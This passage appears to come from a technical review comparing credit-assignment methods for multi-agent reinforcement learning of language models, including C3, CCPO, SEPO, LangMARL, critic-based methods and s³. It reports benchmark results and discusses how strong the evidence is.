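Messages in this test were limited to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048, the MATH500 scores were 89.5 for C3, 88.9 for MAPPO and 89.0 for the best reported version of MAGRPO, while the untrained model scored 88.5. C3's large lead at 512 tokens may therefore come partly from learning to finish within the limit. With the longer limit, C3 kept a clearer lead on AMC23, another set of competition problems, scoring 81.1 against 78.3 for MAPPO. It also used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO and 44% fewer than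 MAGRPO. MAGRPO's training later collapsed, and its final score on MATH500 was 1.9. Each method had only one training run at this limit, so it is hard to tell how often such a collapse would happen.

C3 differs from MAGRPO in both how it arranges runs and how it assigns credit. Training with a shared advantage on the same tree of plans and solutions would have separated the effects of these two differences.

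### CCPO: removing an agent

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, CCPO, that compares the team's result with the result when one agent is absent. In the paper's tests, a Thinker writes some reasoning and a Solver uses it to answer a maths problem. The Solver also answers the problem without the Thinker's message, and CCPO credits the Thinker with the difference in reward. The Thinker gets 1 if only the joint answer is correct, −1 if only the Solver's solo answer is correct, and 0 if both or neither are correct. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so the Solver's reward combines the joint and solo results.

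The solo answer doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so its reward is a valid baseline for the Thinker, though it may be a noisy one. If the pair solves a problem 60% of the time and the Solver alone solves it 56% of the time, the average squared learning signal is 0.60 with the raw reward, 0.49 after subtracting one solo result, and 0.24 after subtracting the pair's average reward. GRPO already subtracts a group average, so also subtracting independent solo results would normally make the Thinker's updates noisier. Li and colleagues adjust the credits before normalising them, which may change this.

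Chen and colleagues criticise agent removal because it measures the value of the agent's presence, whereas C3 measures the value of a particular message. Compared with C3, agent removal shifts the credits of all alternative messages at a decision point by the same amount. This doesn't change their ranking, but it makes credits harder to compare between agents or decision points.

Li and colleagues trained four models on 7,500 maths problems using GRPO. Each cell shows accuracy with a shared reward, then with CCPO:

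| Model | MATH500 | AMC23 | Gaokao 2023 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 60.0 → 61.0 | 20.0 → 35.0 | 43.9 → 41.6 | 13.6 → 14.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 51.8 → 53.4 | 25.0 → 35.0 | 38.7 → 39.5 | 16.5 → 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 75.4 → 77.6 | 57.5 → 45.0 | 57.7 → 59.7 | 24.6 → 26.1 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 78.0 → 79.4 | 42.5 → 52.5 | 58.7 → 57.4 | 26.8 → 27.9 |

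CCPO did worse in both available comparisons on AIME 2025. Li and colleagues conclude that the gains vary across models and datasets. Every score comes from one training run, and CCPO used extra computation for the solo answers. A 60% score on 500 problems has a standard error of 2.2 points from sampling alone, so the MATH500 gains of 1.0 to 2.2 points are weak evidence individually, although CCPO improved the score in all four comparisons. With another optimiser, GSPO, CCPO beat the shared reward in four of ten comparisons, tied in three and lost in three.

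There may also have been little individual credit to assign, since removing the Thinker after training lowered MATH500 accuracy by only 1.4 to 4.6 points in the three models for which Li and colleagues report this test.

### Letting language models judge contributions

In SEPO, Li and colleagues' second method, each agent rates its own contribution and its partner's. The reward starts at 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, and the ratings change it by at most 0.2. For example, if the ratings give the Thinker 70% of the responsibility when its average share is 50%, its reward is 1.04 after a correct answer and −1.04 after a wrong one. SEPO matched or slightly beat the shared reward on MATH500, but it scored 7.5 points lower on AMC23 with the smallest model. Nothing in the method guarantees that the ratings reflect real contributions.

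LangMARL (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) expresses credit entirely in words. After each run, a language model acting as the central critic describes how each agent helped or harmed the result. Other language models turn these comments into suggested changes, combine the suggestions from several runs and rewrite each agent's instructions. The models' parameters never change.

LangMARL had the highest scores on all twelve tasks that Yao and colleagues tested. It beat the next best method by 1.1 points on questions that require facts from several documents, 2.2 on maths and 3.1 on coding. In Pistonball, where a row of pistons has to move a ball, it scored 22.9 with 20 agents, against 14.3 for the next best. Replacing the individual comments with shared feedback lowered performance, which suggests that dividing the credit helped. But Yao and colleagues did not check the comments against replays,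 so a plausible but wrong explanation could also have changed an agent's instructions. They tested mostly older models and name tasks with hundreds of steps as a main limitation.

### When a learned critic helps

Liu and colleagues, who work with Amato, looked at tasks in which the agents respond over several turns. One way to reduce noise without a critic is to sample K joint responses at every turn and continue all of them. For n agents and H turns, this requires

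nK(K^H − 1) / (K − 1)

responses per task. Two agents with four samples per turn need 8 responses for one turn, 40 for two and 680 for four. Liu and colleagues calculate that the variance of the first turn's gradient falls in proportion to 1/K^H, but this assumes that all the final results are independent. Many of them share their early messages, so the real improvement is smaller.

A critic can estimate later rewards from a single run. Liu and colleagues tested CoLLM-CC, which has one central V critic for the team, and CoLLM-DC, which has a local critic for each agent. In short writing tasks with frequent rewards, both did about as well as methods that learn from sampled returns alone. In coding tasks with sparse rewards and in longer Minecraft tasks, the central critic did better, while the methods using sampled returns alone needed substantially more data and the local critics failed to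 converge.

The results with C3 are broadly consistent with this. Its workflow had only two messages, and MAGRPO, which has no critic, beat MAPPO. A critic seems most useful when there are many steps between an action and the reward. CoLLM-CC gives every agent the same temporal-difference error, so its success is evidence for learning to assign credit over time, but does not test whether agents need separate credit.

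Later work by the same group tried to give the critic better information. Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, add a small recurrent network that summarises what each agent knows. During training, the network learns to predict hidden facts about the task and the partner's next action. Both the actors and the central critic use its summaries. The table compares this method, BCMAAC, with an ordinary central critic and a single trained agent. The scores are success rates, or answer-matching scores for the two search tasks:

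| Task | Single agent | Central critic | BCMAAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather resources in Minecraft | 70.1 | 78.4 | 92.8 |
| Build a bridge in Minecraft | 30.1 | 80.6 | 94.4 |
| Search in several languages | 51.9 | 45.1 | 53.2 |
| Search several sources | 19.7 | 47.6 | 58.5 |
| Use a simulated phone | 55.8 | 59.2 | 77.5 |
| Organise files | 66.9 | 58.9 | 73.0 |

These large gains came with a shared advantage, but the summaries also help the actors choose what to write, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from better value estimates. Each task had between 3 and 30 test cases. The critic also sees only the summaries, so if they omit information that affects later rewards, its temporal-difference errors can mislead the actors just as a state critic's can.

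### s³: one advantage for the whole team

*s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for a shared advantage. Its method, s³, trains copies of one language model that work in parallel and can message each other at any time. No agent has a fixed role. The team succeeds if at least one agent finds the answer. A successful team receives a reward of 1 minus a penalty of up to 0.25, which depends on how much of its token allowance it used. A failed team receives 0.

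For each problem, s³ runs eight separate teams. It subtracts the average of the eight rewards from each team's reward and divides by their standard deviation. The result is the advantage for every token the team's members write. Suppose three teams succeed using half their tokens, earning 0.875 each, and the other five fail. Members of the successful teams all get an advantage of about 1.29, and members of the failed teams get about −0.77.

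In one task, each of four agents receives a private number, and the team must produce a sorted list of all the numbers. In the other, the agents search separate copies of the same maze for an exit and can tell each other where they have looked. Jha and colleagues trained each method for 200 updates and tested it on 32 new problems, with six attempts at each.

On the number task, s³ succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 35% for training the model to imitate its own successful teams and 13% for rewarding each agent only for its own correct answer. By the end of training with s³, every agent sent its number to everyone exactly once in about 80% of teams. Early in training, teams that did this succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams that exchanged direct messages, so comparing whole teams was enough to reinforce the behavior. With eight agents instead of the four used in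 training, s³ solved over 25 times as many problems as the best alternative. It still led with twelve agents, but every method performed poorly with sixteen.

In the maze, disabling messages lowered success by 19 points. The fairest control was a group of agents that had trained alone with the same number of runs and then searched independently. With four agents, s³'s advantage over this control was not significant after correction for multiple tests. With six agents, its lead of about seven points was significant. This success depended on first training the model on scripted examples of good searches. Without them, the four-agent team did no better than four independent agents.

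Rewarding each agent only for its own success worked about as well as s³ in the maze, but not in the number task. An agent's number in that task helps only its teammates, so agents with individual rewards learned to wait for others' numbers and often never sent their own. This is a good argument for a shared goal, but not against individual credit, because methods such as COMA and C3 assign individual credit while keeping the shared goal. Jha and colleagues did not test such a method.

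Their setup also made a shared advantage easier to learn from. Each update used 128 or 256 teams, which averaged out much of the noise, and all the agents trained the same network. In the number task, one silent agent makes the whole team fail, so the team's result gives a lot of information about each agent. Independent search gives less. If each agent finds the exit half the time, one agent's success changes the result for a team of four only when the other three fail, which happens one time in eight. For a team of sixteen, it happens one time in 32,768. Jha and colleagues trained only teams of four, so they did not test how well a shared advantage trains larger ones. The models were small, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and each method had one training run per task.
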